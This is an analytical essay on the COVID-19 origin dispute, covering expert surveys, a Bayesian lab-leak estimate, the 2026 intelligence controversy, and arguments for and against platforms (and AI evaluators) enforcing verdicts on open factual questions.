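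Several researchers at the institute fell sick in the autumn of 2019, but reports of their illnesses have been less useful as evidence than their prominence suggests. According to NTD, US agencies concluded in 2023 that the illnesses neither supported nor refuted the hypothesis, because several diseases could have caused the symptoms and some symptoms did not fit COVID-19.

The laboratory case also has a gap, since no public evidence places SARS-CoV-2 or a close ancestor in a Wuhan laboratory before the outbreak. According to the 2021 intelligence review, finding either such evidence or the specific route by which an animal first infected a person would allow a firmer conclusion.

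China could supply evidence on both hypotheses. The WHO asked it for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. By June 2025 China had shared none of this with the WHO or SAGO. The patients' sequences could help test either hypothesis, because they might show how many times the virus entered humans and whether it was spreading before the market outbreak. China's failure to share this information is suspicious, but it doesn't clearly favor either hypothesis, because a government might hide an embarrassing wildlife trade as readily as an embarrassing laboratory.

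### What experts think, and a Bayesian estimate

Specialists clearly favour an animal source, though not unanimously. In February 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, infectious-disease specialists and other experts. On average they gave natural spillover a probability of 77% and a research-related accident 21%. About a fifth thought an accident was the likelier origin. An average of 21% is too high to call the accident hypothesis debunked and much too low for a government to call it the true origin.

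Weissman, a physicist at the University of Illinois, reached almost the opposite conclusion in October 2026. He used Bayes' rule, which starts with the odds between two hypotheses before looking at particular evidence and multiplies them by a factor for each observation. The factor is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true:

odds after the evidence = starting odds × factor 1 × factor 2 × …

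Weissman compared a broad animal hypothesis with one specific laboratory hypothesis, based on a 2018 grant proposal called DEFUSE. In it, EcoHealth Alliance, the Wuhan institute and two universities asked a US defence agency for money to build hybrid coronaviruses and test them in cells and in mice with a human receptor. The agency declined, but Weissman thinks similar work probably went ahead.

For the starting odds, he assumed that nature produces an outbreak of a SARS-like virus about every 20 years, based on the single natural outbreak in 2003. He put the yearly chance of a pandemic from DEFUSE-like research at about 1 in 140, combining his estimates that such research was under way (80%), that it produced an especially transmissible virus (10%) and that the virus escaped (10%).

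| Observation | Factor favouring the laboratory | Running odds, laboratory to animal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | – | 1 to 7 |
| First outbreak in Wuhan | 80 | 11 to 1 |
| No animal host found | 3.5 | 40 to 1 |
| Early adaptation to humans | 3 | 120 to 1 |
| Recently inserted furin cleavage site | 3 | 360 to 1 |
| Pattern of cutting sites in the genome | 3 | about 1,100 to 1 |

Weissman then allowed for his starting odds being off by about a factor of ten in either direction. He averaged the resulting probabilities over a range of starting odds, which moves the result closer to even odds, and got odds of 85 to 1 for a laboratory origin, a probability of nearly 99%.

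Weissman was cautious about some of the factors. The last one concerns the sites where two laboratory enzymes would cut the genome. Cutting there yields six pieces, each short enough to order from a commercial supplier, and draft notes for DEFUSE include a proposal to assemble genomes from six pieces. The pattern occurs roughly three times in a thousand among natural coronaviruses, which at first suggested a factor above 20. But the sequences around the sites match those of the virus's close relatives, and a simulation that accounted for this produced the pattern by chance about 20% of the time, so Weissman reduced the factor to 3.

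The weaker inputs have hardly any data behind them. Weissman says his largest uncertainty is the 10% chance of producing such a transmissible virus. If the true figure were 0.1%, the odds before averaging would fall from 1,100:1 to 11:1. The factor of 80 for Wuhan assumes that the city had only a 1 in 100 chance of hosting a natural outbreak, roughly its share of the region's urban population. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 would by itself cut the 1,100:1 odds to about 110:1.

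How Weissman treats the market matters more than either. He leaves it out of his main calculation and discusses it in an appendix. Of about 40 Asian cities at least as large as Singapore, he counts three that had outbreaks at wet markets after quiet periods, and infers that a market outbreak is only about 15 times more likely when the market is the source. Worobey's figure implies a factor closer to 10,000. Adding that factor to Weissman's table would change the odds from 1,100 to 1 for the laboratory to about 9 to 1 for an animal source. Weissman would object that Wuhan has a very small share of China's wildlife trade, which he thinks lowers the odds of a market origin by another factor of at least ten. A tenfold reduction would only bring the odds back to about even.

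The calculation is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree. It will persuade readers who think the early cases appear to centre on the market only because of how doctors searched, but not those who think the pattern is real. The figure of 85 to 1 allows for doubt about the starting odds, but not fully for this dispute. It also applies to a virus that researchers had modified, so Weissman is defending the claim that the virus was man-made, and his calculation doesn't support the idea that a field worker caught a natural virus.

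### The dispute of 2026

In May 2026, James Erdman, a CIA operations officer who had worked on a task force that Gabbard created, told a Senate committee under subpoena that intelligence managers had repeatedly overruled analysts who favoured a laboratory origin. His written testimony, which Senators Paul and Johnson (2026) sent to the CIA's director, describes two main episodes.

Between 12 and 17 August 2021, just before ODNI published its review, the CIA moved from favouring a laboratory incident to having no consensus. Erdman found no document explaining why. A second change began late in 2022. By his account, eight of ten analysts on a new CIA team supported a laboratory leak, most of them with low confidence, but managers sent the draft back after another intelligence report arrived. By March 2023, six of the team's seven technical experts still favoured a laboratory, and managers replaced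 the conclusion with a statement that "we may never precisely know" the origin.

The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater", according to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*. Erdman gave a detailed account under oath, but much of it rests on what other people told his task force. He also co-founded a group that had campaigned against vaccine mandates and criticised Fauci. He acknowledged that he had found no "smoking gun" showing that officials had agreed to cover anything up.

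On 18 June, the day before she left office, Gabbard released 67 documents and accused Fauci of manipulating the intelligence assessments and lying to Congress. In *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, published on the website Lawfare, DiResta (2026) checked those claims against the documents. DiResta accepts that US money supported coronavirus research involving the Wuhan institute, which was already public knowledge. But she found nothing in the documents that identified a US-funded virus as the ancestor of SARS-CoV-2, and no intelligence judgement that such research had caused the pandemic.

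The documents give a more mixed picture of Fauci's influence than Gabbard's summary does. In June 2021 he recommended scientists for the agencies to consult, and Erdman says the officer in charge of the review followed up on his suggestions. But another official questioned whether to take such advice from a policymaker. When staff considered Fauci as an outside reviewer that July, a colleague ruled him out because many people would see a conflict of interest. He evidently had some say in whom the agencies heard from, but the documents don't establish that he decided their conclusions. DiResta notes that the agencies also consulted experts who disagreed with him.

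DiResta's criticism is more convincing because U.S. Right to Know also found that Gabbard's press release went beyond the documents. That group has filed 45 lawsuits for records on the virus's origin and has published much of the evidence for a laboratory leak. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) also supports DiResta's complaint about padding. It lists one February 2020 meeting agenda twice and includes a student team's 2013 project and an advocacy group's press release.

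This does not refute Erdman, whose main complaint is about CIA records that the agency would not give his task force. DiResta cites a released note in which an official explains that new information had delayed a CIA assessment the day before publication. Erdman also describes a last-minute report, probably the same information, but says several experts thought it did not contradict the earlier evidence. The disagreement is therefore about how much weight the report deserved, and the report remains classified.

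More records may exist that could help. In November, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported that a retired CIA officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's position that it could not release more. The officer said the reports were still readable after censors had removed the sensitive parts.

The release of Fauci's pandemic diaries in July turned the argument back to Fauci himself, and he faced Senator Rand Paul at a hearing on 29 July. When Carlson reviewed the evidence that day, she relied on the market studies and SAGO's report, not the diaries. Fauci's private thoughts and actions could show whether he behaved properly, but not where the virus came from.

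### What moved the ratings

The shift in the spring of 2021 came more from people's willingness to speak than from new discoveries. Scientists had private doubts from the beginning. Weissman quotes a February 2020 message in which Robert Garry, later a co-author of "The Proximal Origin", could not think of a plausible natural route to the furin cleavage site. People can change their minds in a few weeks, but readers of the published paper could not tell how recently Garry and his co-authors had been unsure. In a classified report in May 2020, the Livermore analysts gave equal weight to three scenarios, two of which involved a laboratory origin. So when Facebook consulted health bodies in early 2021, the question looked much more settled in the public record than it was inside the US government.

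Some of the later changes were also disclosures of older views. The FBI's director made headlines with the bureau's conclusion in February 2023, but according to Erdman, the bureau had reached it by March 2021. Fox News' *House subcommittee concludes COVID-19 'most likely' leaked from Wuhan lab* reports that when the council briefed President Biden in August 2021, it did not invite Jason Bannan, the FBI scientist who helped lead the bureau's inquiry, or his colleagues to present their view. Germany's intelligence service had formed its opinion in 2020, five years before newspapers reported it.

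The Energy Department is the clearest case of an agency changing its view because of new evidence. Erdman says that in January 2023 it moved to favoring a laboratory incident, after information emerged in 2022. According to WFDD's *What does the science say about the origin of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic?*, the agencies that back a laboratory leak have shared no evidence, so nobody outside government can judge how good that information was.

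The CIA appears to have changed its position before the new officials took office. John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured the laboratory explanation, became director in late January 2025 and promised to take the agency off "the sidelines". But a US official told The Washington Times (2025) that the CIA had completed its assessment before he arrived and had used no new intelligence. A council memo dated 17 January, three days before President Trump's inauguration, already included the new position. Erdman places the change in November 2024 and says that senior managers had told analysts to choose one side or the other. The CIA apparently changed its position because "undecided" was no longer an acceptable answer, although Ratcliffe's arrival probably helped to make the result public.

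The same memo, described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*, records that two unnamed agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, though the details are redacted. The memo also records that four agencies and the council still favoured a natural origin.

Three agencies favoured a laboratory origin in January 2025, two of them with low confidence. After the change of administration, the White House page and Gabbard's release presented that origin as certain. Their certainty is hard to attribute to evidence, because no finding published since January 2025 would justify treating the agencies' judgement as fact.

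Among scientists, evidence moved opinion mostly towards an animal origin. Worobey signed the May 2021 letter in Science that called both origins viable, then became a leading advocate of the market explanation after studying the early cases. The WHO's joint team called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" in 2021, before the market studies appeared, but by 2025, with those studies available, SAGO would not rule one out. The official rating of the lab-leak hypothesis rose even as the published evidence for the market explanation grew stronger, because the joint team had claimed more in 2021 than anyone could know.

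Official assessments of the claim that the virus was man-made have changed much less, since neither the 2021 US review nor SAGO's 2025 report endorsed it. Most of the official change since Facebook's reversal has therefore concerned accidents in general, and the man-made claim, which is the one Facebook named, is still a minority view.

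## The case against enforcing verdicts on open questions

Facebook lifted its ban on claims that the virus was man-made without any new finding that it was. Some critics think the company should not have needed such a finding. They argue that if nobody knew in February 2021 where the virus came from, Facebook should not have punished people for giving an answer, whichever answer turns out to be right.

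Soave (2021), in *The Media's Lab Leak Debacle*, made this case in the libertarian magazine Reason nine days after the reversal. He objects that Facebook had treated a claim as demonstrably false and then conceded that it might be true. He does not claim that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and says that scientists have no consensus and that the world may never know. He thinks any broad effort to suppress falsehoods will probably also catch "something that seemed untrue but later proved prescient". He is happy for companies and journalists to debate and correct wrong ideas, as long as they don't try to make them unsayable.

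Soave also argues that "misinformation" had come to cover more than falsehoods. Some opponents of the lab-leak hypothesis wanted to suppress it because they expected it to encourage racism, a concern that has no bearing on whether it is true. He distrusts the authorities that platforms relied on. By his account, bad official guidance led millions of Americans to scrub their groceries, and Fauci admitted to understating the herd immunity threshold because he thought the public couldn't handle the real figure.

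UnHerd, a British online magazine, had its own grievance because Facebook had put a warning on one of its articles about the virus's origin. It objected to platforms removing or hiding posts about "still-developing controversies", though it accepted that they should remove posts inciting violence and saw a case for restricting outlandish medical quackery. On the day Facebook lifted the ban, it also announced that it would limit the reach of all posts by people who repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers had rated false. UnHerd took this as a sign that Facebook had learned nothing.

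The remaining rules that UnHerd criticised included a ban on claiming that COVID-19 was no deadlier than seasonal flu. Meta later had to change its position on the death rate too, so the criticism was justified. But UnHerd also wrote that Facebook had admitted to wrongly censoring millions of posts, a figure the company never gave.

### Mill's argument from fallibility

Mill made the philosophical case in 1859, arguing in *On Liberty* that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he is infallible. He objected to deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling sure of the answer.

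Mill argues that it is reasonable to presume an opinion is true when everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, but not to assume it is true in order to stop anyone from refuting it, because people are entitled to rely on an opinion only if others are free to contradict it. This is his answer to the objection that governments act on fallible judgements whenever they levy taxes or go to war, and so may also act on the judgement that an opinion is false and dangerous.

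By this reasoning, a health agency in 2020 could have planned on the assumption that the virus came from an animal, for example by closing wildlife markets, but that assumption would not have justified Facebook in deleting posts that disputed it, because a lack of refutations means little when people aren't free to offer them.

Mill also answers those who would suppress an opinion because it is harmful. He says that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, so the censor would still need to be infallible about the harm. This is a good answer to people who wanted to suppress the lab-leak hypothesis because it might encourage racism. Soave points out that blaming a wet market could just as easily encourage hostility, because it can be used to indict a whole culture's habits. Mill's answer is weaker against Facebook's written test, which required imminent physical harm. He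 relies on discussion to correct people's mistakes over time, and someone who believes a false claim about drinking bleach may be harmed before discussion corrects it.

Mill's argument also covers settled questions. He says that even Newton's physics deserves our confidence only because anyone may challenge it, and that a true belief nobody may question becomes "dead dogma". So his argument doesn't straightforwardly support a rule that protects open questions while enforcing answers to closed ones. Anyone who wants AI systems to meet a truthfulness standard on any subject has to disagree with Mill on some point, as UnHerd does over quackery.

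### How a rule could prolong an error

Mill thought that social stigma silenced more opinions in the England of his day than the law did. People who feared for their livelihoods hid what they thought, which left prevailing opinions "outwardly undisturbed". He would not have been very reassured that Facebook is a company and that anyone whose post it deleted could publish elsewhere. His argument suggests that enforcement could prolong an error if a few experts' early statement is taken for the view of their whole field and those who disagree keep quiet.

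Even sensible people can make this mistake. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of research on how beliefs spread, gives an example with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first person says red, which means they drew at least two reds. The second draws two blues and a red. Together the two draws contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues, so the second person should also say red. After a third announcement of red, a listener seems to have three independent witnesses, but the third person would have said red whatever they drew.

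Economists call this an information cascade. Experiments have largely confirmed that groups fall into cascades and so waste much of the information their members hold. Zollman reports that participants also give later announcements too much weight. When someone ignores the others and announces what their own draw suggests, those who come after benefit.

The first announcements in the origin debate were the letter in The Lancet and "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2". The News Literacy Project's *Upon Reflection* argued in 2021 that science journalists had relied too heavily on outspoken scientists without looking into their conflicts of interest. Kelly McBride of the Poynter Institute, a school for journalists, said many reporters had told her they disregarded the lab-leak theory because Donald Trump was promoting it. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a letter from scientists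 who think their colleagues dismissed the theory prematurely, describes how the dismissal spread from the two expert statements to news reports, fact-checkers and eventually Facebook.

A rule that enforces a verdict penalizes disagreement. Facebook could delete a post and restrict the account or group behind it, and other people punished dissent too. Robert Redfield, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, received death threats after saying in March 2021 that he believed the laboratory explanation. According to Soave, most of the threats came from fellow scientists. If such penalties keep doubters quiet, fewer people look for contrary evidence and less of it turns up. Everyone else then takes the silence for agreement, which seems to justify the rule.

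Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. Journalists and fact-checkers clearly treated a few early statements as a consensus. Silence also misled people, because some scientists and government analysts kept their doubts private. But they did so in the first half of 2020, months before Facebook wrote its rule, so their silence probably helped produce the rule. The argument also requires that the rule then made the silence worse, and there is hardly any evidence on whether it did.

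### What the network models add

Philosophers have built simple models of how a group of researchers can abandon a good hypothesis too early. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman described four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each uses whichever treatment seems better, so only those who favour the new one learn anything about it.

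Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers who try it, C and D, get discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

| Researcher | Initial probability that the new treatment is better | After own result only | After hearing both results |
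|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up below 0.5 and go back to the old treatment. They then get no new evidence about the new treatment, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this wouldn't be very unusual. If D had not heard about C's result, D would have stayed at 0.56 and run another trial, with a 60% chance of a good result that would have put D back at 0.66.

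Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher hears from only two neighbours, settled on the better treatment more often than groups where everyone heard from everyone else, but the fully connected groups learned much faster. In a 2010 follow-up, he found that researchers with stubborn initial beliefs can have the same protective effect as sparse communication, because both preserve a variety of opinions for a while.

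Stomach ulcers are the usual real example. In 1954 an American gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported that no bacteria colonised the human stomach. He used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. On the standard account, most researchers then concentrated on stomach acid until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall made the case that bacteria cause most ulcers. One persuasive study was apparently enough to sustain the error without a ban.

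These models offer only awkward support for free discussion, because the groups in them do better when they communicate less. Taken literally, the models might even justify deleting some posts. Continued testing of the less popular hypothesis protects the group, so a moderation rule does this kind of damage only if it discourages such testing. The philosopher Michael Strevens described a closer parallel, worrying that "a few authoritative pronouncements would stifle much-needed diversity" in how scientists approach a problem.

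*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the benefit of communicating less is fragile. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50% and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. Rosenstock and her co-authors reran the simulation with ten researchers, each treating 1,000 patients per round. The ring network's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

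Larger groups also gained little from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues add that when good data are scarce, researchers have better remedies than sharing less data. They can keep investigating both options even when one looks worse, or demand more data before they accept or reject a theory.

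The origin of COVID-19 looks like a problem hard enough for network structure to matter, because data are scarce and the rival hypotheses predict many of the same observations. In a 2025 review, Zollman accepts that a diversity of approaches matters only when a problem is difficult, and reports that experiments with human subjects support this. Zollman also warns that preserving diversity slows agreement and can polarise a community.

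In Zollman's model, a researcher who gives up on the new treatment stops learning about it, an assumption that also fits the COVID-19 case badly. Someone who favours an animal source can search farms and markets, find nothing, and so produce evidence for a lab leak. SAGO favours an animal source but still asked China for laboratory records. Giving up on the lab-leak hypothesis would therefore not have cut off the evidence as completely as in Zollman's example.

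More recent theory gives no general reason to prefer less communication either. According to *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026), sparse networks keep people responsive to their own private information, while dense networks help people who act later interpret earlier actions and overturn a mistaken pattern. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of information people have.

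### What studies of removal, reversal and trust have found

No study appears to have measured how Facebook's removal of posts about the virus's origin, or its later reversal, affected people's beliefs, their trust in the company or health authorities, or scientists' willingness to speak. The closest research is on other topics and only partly supports the critics.

The closest comparison for removal is Facebook's campaign against vaccine misinformation. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) reports that the company's policies reduced the number of anti-vaccine posts but also removed some pro-vaccine content. Engagement with the remaining anti-vaccine posts repeatedly returned to its earlier level, and those posts became more misleading and more politically polarised. This is good evidence that deleting posts doesn't remove the demand for them.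 But engagement measures what people click on and share, so these results don't show whether removal changed what people believed.

Labels seem to have a more straightforward effect on sharing. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on content moderation, describes a study by Mena in which people were less willing to share fake news on Facebook when it carried a warning. In another study in the review, some participants thought Facebook's COVID-19 labels were necessary and others thought they were politically biased. So labels, though milder than removal, can change what people do, but they still attract suspicion, as removal does.

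The experiments in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* (Wingen, Posten and Dohle, 2025) come closer to a reversed verdict. Participants in Germany read real statements by scientists about COVID-19 and learned after each one whether it had turned out to be correct. One group saw ten statements, eight of which were correct. The other saw statements by the same scientists, only two of which were correct. In a pretest, people who saw the less accurate record reported much less trust in scientists, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

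In a pooled analysis of 3,761 participants, Wingen and colleagues found no evidence that this drop in trust changed people's intentions to keep a distance, wash hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. Critics of premature verdicts are probably right that visible errors reduce trust in experts, but the harm to public health may be smaller than many people assume. A record that is 80% wrong is far worse than one withdrawn claim. However, nobody in the experiment had been punished for disagreeing with the scientists, and such punishment might well make a later correction more damaging.

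The best evidence on willingness to speak comes from *Trust undone* (Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler, 2026), which surveyed 4,089 scientists at German universities and research institutions. It found that scientists who were dissatisfied with media coverage of the pandemic trusted journalism less, and that those who trusted it less were less willing to deal with the media. This fits the idea that experts withdraw from public debate when they dislike how it treats them. But a single survey can't establish that the coverage caused the withdrawal. The scientists were also reacting to journalism in general, which is different from keeping quiet about a laboratory origin for fear of colleagues or moderators.

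Belief in a laboratory origin does go together with distrust of scientists. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a study of seven European countries, found that at least a third of respondents in each country thought the virus had been released, by accident or on purpose. The odds of trusting scientists were less than half as high among people who believed in a deliberate release as among those who didn't (odds ratio 0.43). The experts' early overconfidence may have caused some of this distrust, but it is at least as likely that people who already distrusted scientists were more willing to believe in a deliberate release.

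### What the view would mean for AI

For AI systems, the corresponding rule is that an evaluator should not penalise any position on a factual question while the question is unresolved. A chatbot would pass whether it said the virus came from a market, said it came from a laboratory, or declined to answer. The evaluator could still penalise false statements about the public record of the dispute, such as a claim that SAGO had ruled out a laboratory accident or that researchers had found an infected animal at the Huanan market.

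Such a rule would address one of the main worries Evans and colleagues had about their own proposal, that an official arbiter might entrench its mistakes. An evaluator can't entrench an answer it never enforces. Developers would also have less reason to train every system to give the same answer, so users who consulted several systems might get more than one view.

Some recent modelling supports keeping several views under consideration. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates an old dispute over whether burning releases a substance called phlogiston or takes up oxygen. Eight simulated researchers observed how much gas a burning material took up. Another eight observed whether the material gained or lost mass, which is where the two theories disagree. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers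 kept favouring phlogiston, even though the simulated evidence supported oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to prefer oxygen.

Hallgren and colleagues conclude that an AI system meant to help science should be able to hold more than one theory at a time and communicate how well supported each one is. This is an argument against penalising systems for taking a minority theory seriously. It also counts against systems that blandly list the possibilities, because the better theory spread only when the researchers said which one they favoured. The no-penalty rule allows a system to communicate how well supported each theory is but doesn't require it. A system could tell millions of people that the virus certainly came from a laboratory without being penalised. Proposals to judge how confidently a system makes a claim are meant to address this.

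### How far the case holds

The biggest factual problem for this view is that inquiry continued, and even picked up, during the ban. In the month that Facebook adopted its rule, Segreto, Deigin and their co-authors published their argument that the virus might have been engineered. Redfield spoke out in March. The science writer Nicholas Wade published a widely read case for the laboratory explanation on 5 May, and the letter from 18 scientists appeared in Science nine days later, while the ban was still in force. Facebook had no control over journals and magazines, which probably matter more to virologists than Facebook does.

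The debate might have opened sooner without the rule, but nobody has shown that it would have. A defender of the view could reply that the stigma attached to the hypothesis did the real damage in 2020. That seems right, but scientists and journalists created the stigma without any platform rule against the claim, so abolishing such rules would not by itself prevent another premature consensus.

The case also provides little evidence of how often enforcement goes wrong. Soave adds other examples, such as the platforms' suppression of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden, but he chose them because they had ended in embarrassment. To estimate an error rate, someone would need to check how many verdicts held up in a representative sample of those enforced. Meta's reversals can't replace such a sample, because the company had not had the rest of its list rechecked, and withdrawing a verdict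 doesn't prove that it was false. Even a reliable error rate wouldn't settle how to weigh wrongful removals against the harm done by false posts, which is the question defenders of expert bodies start with.

Finally, someone has to decide which questions are open. That decision is itself a verdict, and it depends heavily on how the evaluator divides up the subject. If the evaluator treats "the origin of COVID-19" as one open question, the rule protects the claim that the virus was built as a weapon, which US intelligence agencies rejected, along with the far more plausible claim that a researcher caught it by accident. If the evaluator rules on each claim separately, it may well decide that the question of whether the virus was man-made is closed, as Facebook did in 2021.

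Recognising that a question is open is usually easier than answering it. When Facebook adopted its rule, the joint team of WHO and Chinese experts had not yet published its report on the virus's origin. A company that checked only whether an official inquiry was unfinished would have known to wait, without understanding any virology. But that test would also reopen any question on which a government ordered an inquiry, however strong the existing evidence.

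## The case for deferring to expert bodies and revising with them

Defenders of expert bodies point to the risk of doing nothing. In January 2020, Meta recalled in its request to the Oversight Board, the WHO's website had a single page about the new coronavirus. Health experts were telling the company that the disease killed about 2% of known patients and had no treatment. Like almost everyone outside the field, Facebook's staff couldn't judge whether a stretch of viral genome looked natural or whether an antimalarial drug stopped a coronavirus, but the WHO could at least ask people who knew.

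False health claims can also injure people before debate corrects them. Experts told Meta that people who believe in a false cure may take more risks and infect others, or turn to a treatment that doesn't work. *The Politics and Perverse Effects of the Fight Against Online Medical Misinformation* (Douek, 2025) quotes an estimate that misinformation may have led as many as 12 million Americans to forgo vaccination, causing about 300 deaths a day. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, the harm would be serious.

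Measures milder than removing posts had limits. The Oversight Board learned that fact-checkers never reviewed the vast majority of posts in their queue. Meta also attached neutral labels that linked to official information without rating the post's accuracy, but found no detectable effect on whether users read or shared misinformation. Experts told the Board that COVID-19 misinformation fell substantially after Meta began removing it, though they lacked the company data that could have established the cause. The Board accepted that in the worst phase of an emergency a company can't consult many experts on every claim, and may have to rely on one health authority.

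Deference also allows for correction, because a rule tied to a source can change when the source does. Early in the pandemic, the WHO and the US Surgeon General said that the public did not need masks, and platforms banned advertisements for them. When the advice changed, the platforms lifted the bans. Facebook likewise cited investigations and expert advice when it reversed its rule on the claim that the virus was man-made. On this view, the reversal showed that the system worked, and it would have been a failure to keep the rule.

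### When to act on an uncertain verdict

Deferring to a body doesn't require certainty that it is right. Let p be the probability that a claim is false, H the harm of leaving a false claim up, and C the cost of suppressing a true one. Leaving the claim up has an expected cost of p × H, and suppressing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. A platform should therefore act when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

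Suppose the WHO's advice makes a platform 80% sure that a claim is false. If removing a true claim is as bad as leaving up a false one, the platform should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be false, including this one. If removing a true claim is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83%, and the platform should leave the post up. So two people who agree about the evidence can disagree about removal because they weigh the errors differently.

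Respondents to the 2024 expert survey gave a laboratory accident an average probability of 21%, which makes the claim about 79% likely to be false, close to the 80% figure. At that probability, removing the claim makes sense only if suppressing it when it is true is less than about four times as bad as leaving it up when it is false.

A post promoting a false cure such as drinking bleach is almost certainly wrong, may kill someone, and can be deleted with hardly any loss. False claims about the pandemic's origin do mostly indirect harm, such as scapegoating, but suppressing a true one could do serious harm, because if a laboratory accident did start the pandemic, a delay in finding out would leave other laboratories running the same risks. For origin claims, I would therefore put C, the loss from removing a true claim, at many times H, the harm from leaving up a false one, so a platform should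 remove a claim only if it is nearly certain that the claim is false. In early 2021 nobody could be nearly certain that there had been no accident. The claim that the virus was man-made was less likely to be true, so the case for removing it was stronger, but a platform that was 95% sure it was false should still have left it up if C was more than 19 times H.

Claims about cures don't always pass the test either. In January 2021 the Oversight Board overturned Facebook's removal of a French post that called hydroxychloroquine, combined with an antibiotic, a cure for COVID-19. Because people in France couldn't get the drugs without a prescription, the Board found it unclear how the post would cause imminent harm. Facebook restored the post but kept its general rule, because the WHO had advised that people who believe in a cure are less likely to keep their distance or wear masks. Facebook was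 estimating H for a claim repeated around the world, not just for one post in France as the Board was.

The threshold also depends on the measure. Suppose a label does a fifth as much damage to a true claim as removal does, and prevents half as much harm from a false one. If C is five times H for removal, the threshold is about 0.83 for removal and 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, for a label. A platform that was 80% sure a post was false should then label it but not remove it.

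Expert bodies can supply only part of this calculation. The WHO is well placed to estimate how likely a health claim is to be false and how much harm it would do, but it has no special knowledge of what a society loses when a true claim disappears from public debate. A platform that defers to the WHO about facts still has to decide how to weigh that loss against the harm from false claims.

### How often later evidence overturns a verdict

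Deferring to expert bodies is more attractive if the verdicts that platforms enforce usually hold up. The closest thing to a count is Meta's own list, which contained about 80 claims in 2022. By then the company had changed its position on at least two others, about the virus's origin and its death rate, which makes two out of 82, or about 2.4%. Adding the three related claims about a new or patented virus that Facebook took off its list in 2021 makes five out of 85, or about 6%. But Facebook took those three off because it had no assessment of their harm, and nobody had found them to be true.

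Either figure could be too low, because Meta had not had the rest of its list rechecked. Counting the posts it restored on appeal doesn't help, since an appeal reviews whether a moderator applied a rule correctly, not whether the verdict behind the rule was right.

Medical research offers a larger sample. Cochrane, an international organisation, publishes systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and assess their combined evidence. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) used a language model to classify the conclusions of 16,501 Cochrane reviews as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, or 33%. If the 12,122 questions with only one review are counted as unchanged, the rate falls to 3.7%. The true rate is probably between the two, because reviewers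 are more likely to return to a question when new evidence has appeared.

The totals that Vladika and colleagues give for the old and new verdicts also reveal what kind of change took place:

| Change in verdict | Questions | Share of the 1,535 reviewed again |
|---|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to a firm verdict | 237 | 15.4% |
| From a firm verdict to "not enough information" | 160 | 10.4% |
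| From "supported" to "refuted", or the reverse | 115 | 7.5% |

In 2021, the man-made claim's rating moved from "debunked" to "unresolved", which resembles the second row. Complete reversals were the least common change.

These rates don't transfer directly to moderation. Cochrane's reviews cover questions that researchers consider worth studying, while Meta's list included claims that vaccines cause magnetism, so the verdicts that moderators enforce should hold up more often than Cochrane's. But Cochrane's reviewers were not judging a virus that scientists had known about for only a few weeks.

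The origin reversal can't show how often expert verdicts fail, because people remember it for being a reversal. Suppose a platform enforces 100 verdicts, five of them fail, and journalists write only about the failures. Someone who follows the news will then know of five verdicts, all of them wrong. In *The Governmental Fight Against Mis- and Disinformation During a Worldwide Health Crisis*, Boeke and Mittemeijer-Ooteman conclude that authorities and platforms suppressed valid science on the origin of the virus, its spread through the air and the effectiveness of masks. Even if they are right about all three, three cases can establish only that such failures happen.

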